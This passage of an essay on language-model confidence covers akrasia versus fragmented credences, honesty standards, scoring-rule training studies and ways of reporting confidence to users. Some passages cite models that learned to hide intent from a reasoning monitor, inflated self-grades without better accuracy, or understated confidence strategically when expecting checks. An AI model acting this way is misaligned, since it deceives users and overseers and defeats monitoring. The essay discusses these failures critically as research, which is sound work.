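If the model has a single belief, *z* should predict its behavior on every task, and the internal signals should add little to that prediction. Any steering that changes its behavior on one task should also change its behavior on the others to match. A token probability of 0.95 that had no influence on any later task would then be a poor measure of what the model believes.

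If the model's beliefs are fragmented, adding a second hidden variable should improve predictions of its behavior, and steering one confidence signal should change its behavior on some tasks but not others. The lookup would help show whether the second variable is a second credence or only caution.

The same design could test for akrasia if one copy had to judge whether its evidence justified its answer before it planned the delivery.

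## What each description implies for honesty training

An honest speaker asserts only what they believe, with as much confidence as they have. Developers hold models to a similar standard. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true" and "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". The wording matters because Anthropic uses the document in training.

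According to the same passage, Claude should also have calibrated uncertainty, which is a separate requirement. The model in the earlier geography example, with 95% internal confidence and 60% accuracy, can meet both requirements only if its internal confidence becomes better calibrated. Training that changes only the model's words can match its stated confidence to its internal confidence or to its accuracy, but not to both.

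### Where the standard becomes ambiguous

"The confidence it actually has" refers to a single number only if the model has a single credence. If the Astana model has one credence of 0.95, its "60%" falls short of the standard, and how bad this is depends on why the model hedged. A hedge due to habit or lost information is a mistake, while one meant to avoid blame is closer to what Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

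Suppose the model is fragmented, with a credence of 0.95 in its answer when naming the capital and 0.60 when rating that answer. Its "60%" is then a sincere report of the credence available for the rating task, and "95%" would be an overstatement. Judged by the credence that guides the naming, however, "95%" would be accurate and "60%" is too low. Defining honesty as matching an assertion to the belief behind it doesn't settle which credence the model should report, because "Astana" and "60%" are both assertions and have different beliefs behind them.

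A fragmented model can mislead its users without being dishonest, so training that only rewards sincerity would not fix the fragmentation. In the same way, if Lewis described Princeton from one map on Monday and another on Tuesday, he would be sincere both times, and trying harder to be sincere wouldn't help him.

An akratic model can meet the honesty standard and stay akratic, because it can honestly say both that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana and that its evidence doesn't justify believing it.

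Anthropic adds that once Claude has finished reasoning, it should act consistently with that reasoning. A model would break this rule if it decided in its written reasoning that its evidence was too weak, then asserted "Astana" without qualification. It could comply equally well by withdrawing the answer, mentioning its doubt, or reasoning its way to a different conclusion.

### What training should change

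The accounts put the fault in different places, so they give different training targets.

| Fault | Training target | A false success |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | Revise the belief or the judgement against it, whichever is less well supported | The model stops mentioning its doubt, or gives up good answers |
| Fragmentation | Let the process that rates the answer use the information behind the answer, and the reverse | The rating copies the answer's probability |
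| Faulty report | Retrain the step from the credence to the words | The number improves only in the format used in training |
| Deliberate understatement | Remove whatever makes understating pay | The model states 95% when it expects a check and hedges elsewhere |

The training target also differs. If the report is faulty, the credence behind it is 0.95 and the model should learn to say "95%". Miao and Ungar's steering system corrects reports in a similar way while the model runs, although it aims at the model's estimated accuracy. If the model is fragmented, it has no single credence until the fragments are combined. The rating process may use the fact that Kazakhstan has renamed its capital more than once, while the naming process uses only a strong memory of the word "Astana". A model that combined the two might arrive at 0.85, and training it to say "95%" would discard a good reason for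 doubt.

For a deliberate understatement, scoring rules offer a way to change the incentives. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a model for stating confidence *p* as follows:

- 2*p* − *p*² if the answer is right
- −*p*² if the answer is wrong

If a model has a credence of *q* in its answer and states a confidence of *p*, its expected reward is *q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². This is highest when *p* equals *q*, and any misstatement lowers it by the square of the difference between them. Stating 60% with a credence of 0.95 would lower the Astana model's expected reward by 0.35², or about 0.12.

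A penalty from elsewhere can undo this. Suppose user complaints add a further penalty of 2*p* whenever the model is wrong. Its best policy is then to state 2*q* − 1, so it reports a credence of 0.8 as "60%". The model now understates its confidence because doing so lowers its expected total penalty, and retraining its choice of words won't have a lasting effect while the penalty for complaints remains.

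Standard training can create the opposite incentive. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* reports that a model learns to guess when it is unsure, and describes a method called RLCR that adds a Brier score to the reward. This penalises confident wrong answers and needlessly doubtful right ones. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a logarithmic rule to similar effect. A plain logarithmic rule is much harsher on confident mistakes than Guo and colleagues' rule. If an answer graded as right or wrong is stated with 95% confidence and is wrong, the penalty is about 3.0 under the logarithmic rule and 0.90 under theirs.

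We can't tell from these rewards which fault a model had, because a model gets more reward for using any information that predicts whether it is right, whatever its source. The same reward could therefore give a fragmented model access to information it couldn't use before, correct how a model puts its confidence into words, or give a model an incentive to be candid. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at what else the training changed.

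None of these rewards deals with akrasia, either, because they concern only how likely an answer is to be right.

### Which attitude should yield

Agolli points out that the usual requirement of rationality only forbids believing something while judging the belief unjustified. An akratic model can therefore satisfy it by giving up either the belief or the judgment.

Philosophers who accept the requirement disagree about whether a person should give up the belief or the judgement when the warning behind the judgement is misleading. Some hold that the warning defeats the belief's original justification, so the person should give up the belief. Michael Titelbaum holds that a person can't be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the person should give up the judgement. Others deny the requirement and think both attitudes can be justified at once.

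A developer can't wait for this to be settled, and might build in what Agolli calls the veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the model's self-assessment rejects. The best argument for the veto comes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, even though she thinks a belief can stay justified despite a misleading warning. She argues that people who ignore such warnings are still open to criticism, because warnings are usually right and people can't normally tell which ones are misleading. To do so, they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. If models are in the same position, their best policy is to obey every credible warning.

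The argument may not apply to models, because it assumes that an agent can use whatever sensitivity it has to its own errors when it assesses itself. Agolli's imaginary software agent, described earlier, violates this assumption because it has an internal signal that it can't use when assessing itself.

### The cost of a veto

Of the 1,000 conclusions in Agolli's earlier example, 100 are sound. The agent keeps the 140 that have its internal signal, of which 95 are sound. To compare policies, Agolli scores each sound conclusion kept as +1, each unsound one kept as −1, and each one dropped as 0. Dropping all 1,000 scores 0, keeping them all scores −800, and keeping only the 140 with the signal scores 95 − 45 = 50.

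Agolli then gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning.

| Internal signal | Check result | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approve |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drop | Reject |

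The self-assessment depends only on the check's result. It approves conclusions with a favourable result because 40 of those 60 are sound, and rejects the rest because only 60 of those 940 are. It is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, which seems like a good reason to give it a veto.

But the veto changes the outcome only for the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong about 57 of these, so imposing the veto lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. Similarly, a spellchecker is right about nearly every word in a book on Kazakhstan, but many of the words it flags are correctly spelled names.

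The rejections are still useful. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same points at stake, and can give up 0.2 points to find out for certain whether a conclusion is sound before reporting it. The self-assessment approves 39 conclusions, only one of which is unsound, so checking them all would lose more points than it saved. It rejects 101, of which 44 are unsound. Reporting these unchecked scores 13 points, while checking them first scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8.

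| Policy | Points for keeping | Points for reporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 140 and check the disputed ones before reporting | 50 | 73.8 | 123.8 |
| Keep all 140 and report them unchecked | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Veto the disputed ones and report the rest unchecked | 37 | 37 | 74 |

So the agent can get the best score while remaining akratic, if it keeps the disputed conclusions and treats its own disapproval as a reason to check them, but it doesn't have to be akratic to get that score. Repairing the fragmentation would let its self-assessment use the signal. Agolli notes that the agent would then approve the disputed conclusions, since 57 of 101 is more than half, and could still mark them for checking.

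The example depends on its numbers, as Agolli acknowledges. A 56% chance of being sound is a weak reason to keep a conclusion. Under the scoring from the bet on Astana, where a mistake loses two points instead of one, keeping all 140 conclusions would score 95 − 90 = 5, and the veto would raise this to 38 − 2 = 36. Still, a self-assessment's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it should override the model's conclusions. A developer needs to know its accuracy on the disputed cases and how serious each kind of mistake is there.

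### Why rewarding agreement doesn't help

A developer might avoid choosing between the two attitudes by rewarding the model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli argues that the model could earn this reward by making its conclusions or its self-assessments worse, as well as by improving them. It could drop every conclusion it criticises, or its self-assessments could approve whatever it already believes, which Agolli calls an echo.

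An echo can do harm, as in the case of an auditing agent that concludes a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent correctly judges in its self-assessment that nothing else supports the conclusion, but it keeps the conclusion anyway. The conflict looks just like the software agent's, but here the agent should give up the belief. An echo would instead suppress the self-assessment, the only part of the agent that detected the mistake.

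Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 conclusions, each with 100 sound ones. In both groups, the agent rejects every conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps 140 anyway, so the conflicts are equally frequent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Score for keeping, before the veto | 50 | −50 |
| Score for keeping, after the veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments, before the echo | 900 | 900 |
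| Correct self-assessments, after the echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto harms group A and helps group B, and the echo does the reverse. A rule based only on whether the two attitudes conflict must treat both groups alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Conflict can even become more common as a model improves. For example, if the auditing agent had at first overlooked the problem with the identifiers, it would have become akratic when its self-assessment improved.

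### Comparative Authority

Agolli instead proposes a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, the rejection is a reason to scrutinise the conclusion but not automatically to withdraw it. Developers should let the self-assessment force a withdrawal only if they have evidence that this makes the agent better at telling which of the conclusions it would otherwise keep rest on sound reasoning. The information that guides the agent's beliefs should also be able to correct the self-assessment, but the self-assessment should not merely repeat those beliefs.

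Agolli wants a conflict to trigger an investigation that does more than repeat the method behind the disputed conclusion. The self-assessment should use the internal signal as one input among several and keep some checks of its own. It can also have more authority over actions than over beliefs, so the Astana model could keep its belief but hold the delivery until someone confirms the city.

To apply Comparative Authority, someone has to establish which of the disputed conclusions came from sound reasoning, not just which were correct, and evidence of that is hard to get. A developer who had enough of it could also use it to train the self-assessment directly, which might remove many of the conflicts. Until then, the principle is most useful as a reason not to treat fewer conflicts as progress.

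### Training with a scoring rule

Guo and colleagues used their reward to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers for which the model stated a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

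The improvement was more uneven than these figures suggest. In the paper's other evaluations, the trained model's overall calibration error ranged from 0.036 to 0.133. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions and the easiest of the five test sets, the error only fell from 0.242 to 0.211. The trained model got 68.4% of these questions right, but its average confidence was about 48%, and even on the questions it got right, its confidence averaged 54.5%. On this set, training replaced overconfidence with the kind of hedging the Astana model shows.

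Guo and colleagues then compared the model's activations before and after training, at the point where it writes its confidence. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same geometry, every layer scored close to 1. They also read off the confidence rating implied by each layer's activations. Before training, right and wrong answers both ended up with high ratings, but after training the late layers moved many of the wrong answers to low ratings. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak confidence signal and that training made the model better at putting that signal into words.

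In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning whenever it reached a doubtful step. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. Wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59% of all responses, though right answers with the marker also rose, from under 1% to 10%. Unlike the first experiment, this training changed the geometry of the late layers, even though the weights changed by similar amounts and in similar places in both experiments.

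For stated confidence, the result favours the faulty-report explanation, in which the model had the information but lost most of it when producing the rating. It doesn't rule out fragmentation. The weights that changed most included those that determine what information passes from one token to another, so the model may now be using information in its ratings that it didn't use before. The reward also depended on whether answers were right, so the model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

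Offering the model bets could distinguish these possibilities. If training only improved how the model puts its confidence into words, the model should accept and decline the same bets as before. If training added information to a credence that both the rating and the bets draw on, the bets the model accepts should change too.

### A failure and a rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the first attempt at training made stated confidence worse. Cacioli had published the plan in advance, including the results that would count as failure. The model was Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.554), while a probe on its last layer reached 0.805.

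Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, together with the target. To avoid teaching it falsehoods, the plan excluded every question where the most common answer was wrong. The AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the plan's rule required Cacioli to stop.

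The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model learned to say "95%" every time because that was almost always right in training. When Cacioli put the excluded questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 from the spread of the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training only on cautious examples should produce the opposite failure, a model that hedges on everything.

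Cacioli calls the rescue exploratory because it wasn't part of the published plan, and it used only one small model and one training run. The model rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time and answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both ratings were too extreme. Accuracy on the trivia questions was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

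This result doesn't clearly favour a faulty report, because the training targets weren't the model's own confidence. The activations did contain information that the model's stated confidence reflected only after training. But although Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, they count right answers, which requires an answer key. If the model had answered "Almaty" all ten times, its agreement would have been perfect and its target would have been 5%. Training on that target teaches a model to doubt an answer it gives every time. That may well be useful to a reader, but it is a new judgement about the model's reliability rather than a more faithful report of an old belief.

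### Training for faithful reports

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the honesty standard because they trained models to state confidence that matches their internal confidence, which they measured by agreement across samples. The models wrote a confidence score after each sentence, and the main reward depended on how closely the scores matched this agreement. Smaller parts of the reward covered accuracy, calibration and format.

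The model also had to predict what share of its scores would be faithful. If it predicted 0.9 and the true share was 0.5, its self-judgement scored 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If a response was more faithful than average, its effect on training was multiplied by one plus this score, here 1.84. Among these more faithful responses, the ones the model had judged accurately therefore counted for more.

The models trained on 2,000 questions from one set and faced ten sets in testing.

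| | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| with the self-judgement score added | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| with the self-judgement score added | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The gains carried over from trivia to mathematics and other subjects, which suggests the models learned more than a habit of wording. If a model had only learned when people tend to hedge about trivia, its scores shouldn't reflect how much its own answers to a mathematics problem would vary. The trained models seem to have gained some general way of using that information when they write a score. Either better translation of a single credence into a score or new access between fragments could explain this.

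It is harder to tell whether training changed the models' stated confidence or their internal confidence. The reward was for agreement between the two, so Agolli's objection applies in a modified form. A model can reach agreement by changing its stated scores or by changing how much its answers vary. Internal confidence did change, because the Brier score of the sampled confidence improved from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen, with no loss of accuracy.

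This training can also make a model less accurate. Liu and colleagues selected their training questions by asking the model how well its words matched its confidence, then choosing those with the highest and lowest scores. When they used random questions instead, Qwen's faithfulness still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.23. Someone who measured only the agreement between stated and internal confidence would have missed that drop and judged the training successful.

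None of the three studies tested for akrasia. Liu and colleagues' training comes closest because the model judges whether its own scores are faithful, but a model can confidently judge that without judging whether its evidence is good enough.

### Training one channel at a time

A model can also learn to satisfy a reward without changing what the reward was meant to change. Agolli cites several examples. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model optimised against a monitor of its written reasoning eventually learned to hide its intent. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when a model was rewarded according to the grades it gave its own work, the grades rose but its accuracy didn't. More generally, optimising a model against an internal readout, such as a probe, can make the readout unreliable.

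If a developer penalises the Astana model for writing "I'm not certain" next to correct answers, the model will probably stop writing it. But if a separate credence or a general caution produced the phrase, the model may still decline bets and ask people to check its deliveries, and users will have lost the only sign of doubt they could see.

Developers can guard against this by reserving some measures for testing. Agolli proposes comparing a veto, a reward for agreement, and training that gives the self-assessment better access while preserving its own checks. Each would be tested on the same investigations, some sound and some with known flaws, alongside a control model with no incentive to agree. For the Astana model, a developer could train on stated confidence alone and test the bet, the lookup and the delivery afterwards. If the model then says "95%" but still turns down a bet with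 a positive expected payoff at any probability above 67%, training has changed its stated confidence without changing the credence or caution behind its bets.

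## Which confidence signal a model should report

If a developer can read both confidence figures for the Astana answer, 60% and 95%, but can display only one, the better choice depends on what the user wants to know.

### Three questions about one answer

A traveller addressing a parcel wants to know how likely the model's answer is to be right. Someone auditing the model's honesty wants to know how confident the model is. A company that lets the model book deliveries may want to know whether it will stand by its answer, because that affects how many bookings go ahead without human involvement.

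For the traveller, the best signal is the one with the best record on similar answers, even if it has nothing to do with what the model believes. It could come from a probe, a count of repeated samples or a second model. No single source is best everywhere. On Kumaran's multiple-choice questions, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62–0.80, against 0.51–0.68 for stated confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. There, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors.

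The auditor needs to measure the model's belief itself. A capable model's stated probability may be a good measure, since Smolin and Wilder found that it predicted the model's other choices nearly as well as all its remaining answers did. A probe trained to predict whether answers are right or wrong is less suitable, because it can pick up signs of difficulty that don't affect the model's own confidence.

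Stated confidence is a reasonable choice for the company, since Kumaran found that it predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But a model may commit to an answer and then abandon it when a user disagrees. In experiments that tested this, token probability was the signal that predicted whether it would.

A model can also change its preferred action without being challenged. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked the probability agents gave to their eventual action at successive points in their written reasoning. Even when that probability was above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the agent's preference would switch at least once more.

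### Letting the track record decide

The traveller's question has a definite answer if the developer has kept a record of similar answers. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a share *a* of the answers are right and the model reports *p* for all of them, then:

Brier score = *a*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *a*)*p*² = (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

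The last term is the same whatever the model reports, so the report closer to *a* gets the lower, better score.

| Share of similar answers that are right | Score for reporting 0.95 | Score for reporting 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.066 | 0.174 |
| 62% | 0.345 | 0.236 |

Reporting 95% and reporting 60% score equally when the record is 77.5%, halfway between them. The developer should show 95% if the record is higher and 60% if it is lower, though showing the record itself (93% or 62%) would score slightly better. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model is akratic or fragmented, so the traveller should see the same number from either model if the two figures and the record are the same.

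With the 62% record, the more accurate report may be less faithful to the model's credence. If that credence is 0.95, reporting 0.95 is perfectly faithful, but reporting 0.60 gets a better Brier score. The developer can avoid this conflict by changing the wording to "Answers like this are right about 62% of the time," which describes a record. A model can report that sincerely even if it is more than 62% confident in this particular answer.

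The hard part is deciding which answers count as similar. A model might be right about 93% of all capitals but only 62% of those that have changed their names. Astana belongs to both groups, and the two records support opposite reports. The narrower group seems more relevant, but few countries have renamed their capitals, so the 62% figure would rest on very little data.

### A comparison on forecasting questions

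*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) compared a probe with stated confidence. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained further in forecasting. The model usually received some news articles with each question, reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The prompt explained that a Brier rule would determine its score, so the model had been told that misplaced confidence would lower it.

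Over 3,020 responses, the probe and the stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's calibration error was less than half as large (0.044 against 0.093). Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% but much too high over 50%. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

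The probe's advantage shrank on questions from new sources:

| Calibration error | Probe | Stated confidence | Reduction with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test questions | 0.044 | 0.093 | 53% |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | 28% |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | 21% |

On the Al Jazeera questions, the probe was worse calibrated than stated confidence had been on the original questions. A developer who chose the probe for its performance on those original questions would have been relying on results that didn't carry over. Stated confidence also did poorly on the Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC of 0.587, not much better than chance.

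Sarfati and colleagues' comparison of the probe with stated confidence can't establish their conclusion that the overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". They trained the probe on thousands of right and wrong answers but left the stated confidence as it was. A lookup table involves no self-knowledge, yet one that turned "93%" into 70% and "75%" into 44% would also have reduced the calibration error. It would have left the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order.

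Their own experiment on competition mathematics supports this suspicion. They used a version of Qwen3 8B trained to state calibrated confidence, and adjusted its stated confidence to match accuracy. The adjusted figures were slightly better calibrated than the probe (an error of 0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

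The case for using the probe is stronger with other models. On forecasting questions, GLM-4.5-Air's probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for its stated confidence. The probe still did better when Sarfati and colleagues left out responses whose reasoning had revealed a probability. Adjusting the stated confidence with a lookup table that kept the answers in order could not have closed that gap, because AUROC depends only on the order. So a developer who finds that a signal is badly calibrated should first try adjusting it, and switch to another signal if it also ranks answers poorly.

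### What people hear in a hedge

If the model hedges in words, the listener also has to interpret them. In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues published data on how native speakers of seven languages interpret hedges, including the English readings mentioned earlier. On average, a phrase suggested a range of probabilities 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi, with the other languages in between, so hedges were imprecise in all seven.

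The position of the range varied too. Italian speakers placed the average phrase between 47% and 69%, and Japanese speakers placed it between 34% and 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence than most others in the weakest phrases, while Japanese speakers heard less in the strongest. Some of this variation may come from the phrases rather than the speakers, because a language model wrote a separate set in each language. Only seven to ten people per language rated them. Still, a developer who tunes a model's hedges on English readers has little reason to expect the same effect on Japanese readers.

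The annotators judged how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct, which is the auditor's question. The traveller needs to know how likely the answer is to be correct. A reader might take "it may be Astana" to express about 50% confidence and still think the answer is probably right, because they believe chatbots hedge about everything. Another might take a firmer phrase to express 90% confidence but trust the answer less than that. The study shows how confident people think a model is, but they need to know more than that to decide whether to post the parcel.

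### Five ways to report

A developer has at least five options for the Astana answer. The wording here is illustrative, and so is the 85%.

| Option | What the user sees | Whom it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Report the internal signal | "Astana (95%)" | The traveller, if the signal has a good record |
| Keep the hedge | "I'm not certain, but it may be Astana" | The company, if it has checked which hedges lead the model to hold back |
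| Combine the signals | "Astana (85%)" | The traveller, if each signal adds something |
| Report both | "Astana. Self-rating 60%, token probability 95%" | The auditor |
| Flag the disagreement and check | "Astana. My signals disagreed, so I looked it up" | The traveller, if a mistake would be costly |

The internal signal is attractive because it can pick up information missing from the model's words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a December account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its text may therefore reveal less about how it reached an answer.

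The best objection is that nobody yet knows how to read these signals reliably enough to show one to a user unchecked. A probe can fail on new subjects, as it did on the Al Jazeera questions, and token probability reflects the wording as well as the claim. Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language, but they may not solve the problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two copies of a model. One copy describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

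Such a tool might describe the Astana model as "sure of the city, unsure which name is current", which would be more useful than a number. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check them directly, because they don't know what an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore corroborated their case studies with other methods. Lindsey writes that tools for translating internal activity into text now underlie Anthropic's production monitors, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. His remark is about safety monitoring, but it applies at least as strongly to a confidence figure on a user's screen, since most users have no second method to check it with.

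Reading a hedge requires no access to the model's internals, and people understand hedges without training. Hedges can also be better calibrated than the internal signal. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions, hedges had a calibration error of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for token probability, the internal signal, though both errors are very large.

Stated confidence is also unstable, which is a more serious problem than vagueness for anyone who wants to act on it automatically. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for a confidence rating again with an equivalent prompt. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a rule that accepted answers rated 0.8 or higher, the new wording reversed 4–9% of decisions. Stated confidence may still be good enough for deciding which answers to check first, because ratings can rank answers usefully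 without being calibrated, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

If the signals have different errors, combining them should help, and Liu and colleagues did sometimes get better accuracy that way. But a plain average of the Astana figures is hard to defend. The average, 0.775, scores 0.089 with the 93% record and 0.260 with the 62% record, which puts it between the other two reports both times. A better method is to look up how often the model was right in past cases where it stated about 60% and had a token probability of about 0.95. The result could be anywhere, even outside the range from 0.60 to 0.95.

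Combining confidence signals may add little. Meyer and colleagues mixed stated confidence with sample agreement in fixed proportions and found no reliable benefit. When Kumaran used token probability and two kinds of stated confidence together to predict correctness, the stated ratings uniquely accounted for a median of only about 2% of the explained variation. A better combination may still exist, but developers who want to report a combined figure should show that it beats the best single signal on questions not used to fit it.

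Reporting both stated confidence and token probability is the most candid option, and an auditor should have both. The traveller is unlikely to know what a token probability is, and could easily choose whichever figure lets them skip a trip to the library. Collecting the two signals together can also change the token probability. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the calibration error of token probability was 0.11 when the model only chose an option letter and 0.28 when it also had to produce a hedge, after seeing five examples.

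Plainer labels would help. A label such as "Answers like this are right 93% of the time, though the model rated this one at 60%" would give the traveller a number to act on and show the auditor the mismatch. The traveller would still wonder why the model's confidence was lower than usual.

When a model's stated and internal confidence disagree, it can treat the disagreement as a reason to look the answer up, instead of asking the listener to weigh the two figures. This is close to Agolli's Comparative Authority, under which a model's doubt about its conclusion is a reason to scrutinize the conclusion but not automatically to withdraw it.

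Whether the check is worthwhile again depends on how often such answers have been right. Under the scoring used earlier for the bet and the lookup, if they are right 93% of the time, answering immediately earns 0.79 points on average and looking up the capital first earns 0.80, so the choice hardly matters. If they are right 62% of the time, answering immediately loses 0.14 points on average, while looking it up still earns 0.80.

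A check should also bring in new evidence. Sarfati and colleagues sorted questions by how widely a larger forecasting model spread its probability over possible answers before it reasoned. On the third of questions with the widest spread, the model was right 9% of the time when it answered at once and 13% after reasoning. The articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer for only 5% of these questions, so thinking for longer couldn't supply the missing fact. Sarfati and colleagues suggest fetching more articles for such questions but haven't tested this.

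Flags miss every mistake on which the signals agree. If the model had answered "Almaty" with 95% stated confidence and a token probability of 0.95, nothing would have triggered a lookup. Similar errors occurred in Meyer and colleagues' test, where all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A developer therefore also needs to check some unflagged answers.

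For an ordinary user, the most defensible choice is to report a confidence figure adjusted for how often the model's similar answers have been correct. If the signals disagree and a mistake would be serious, the model should also look the answer up. The raw signals are more useful to auditors and developers, who can find out what each one measures.

### Where the accounts change the advice

Which of the three accounts is correct makes little difference to the traveller, who can rely on the record. It could matter indirectly if the record is about to become outdated. For instance, if the Astana model states 60% to avoid complaints, a developer who changes how the model handles complaints will also change what "60%" means and will have to collect a new record.

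They make a large difference to the auditor, whose question has one correct answer only if the model has a single credence.

If the model is fragmented, it has no single confidence to report, and a combined figure of 0.85 might not guide anything it does. An honest report would have to name the task, for example "95% when naming the capital, 60% when deciding whether to bet on it". The company with the delivery service would want the credence that guides bookings, which might match either figure or neither, and would have to find it by watching which bookings the model makes and which it holds back.

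An akratic model should tell the listener that it doubts whether its confidence is justified. A number can't convey this doubt, because the model's stated and internal confidence can match, in which case the traveller would see only "Astana (95%)". The model should add something like "My sources come from different years and disagree about the name, so I don't think I'm entitled to be this sure."

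The doubt a model reports may be mistaken, as it was for Agolli's imaginary software agent, and users might discard good answers because of it. That is a good reason for the model to give its grounds for the doubt as well as the verdict. "My evidence doesn't justify this" on its own leaves the traveller no better informed than "I'm not certain" did. If the model explains that its sources come from different years, the traveller can settle the doubt by finding a recent map.
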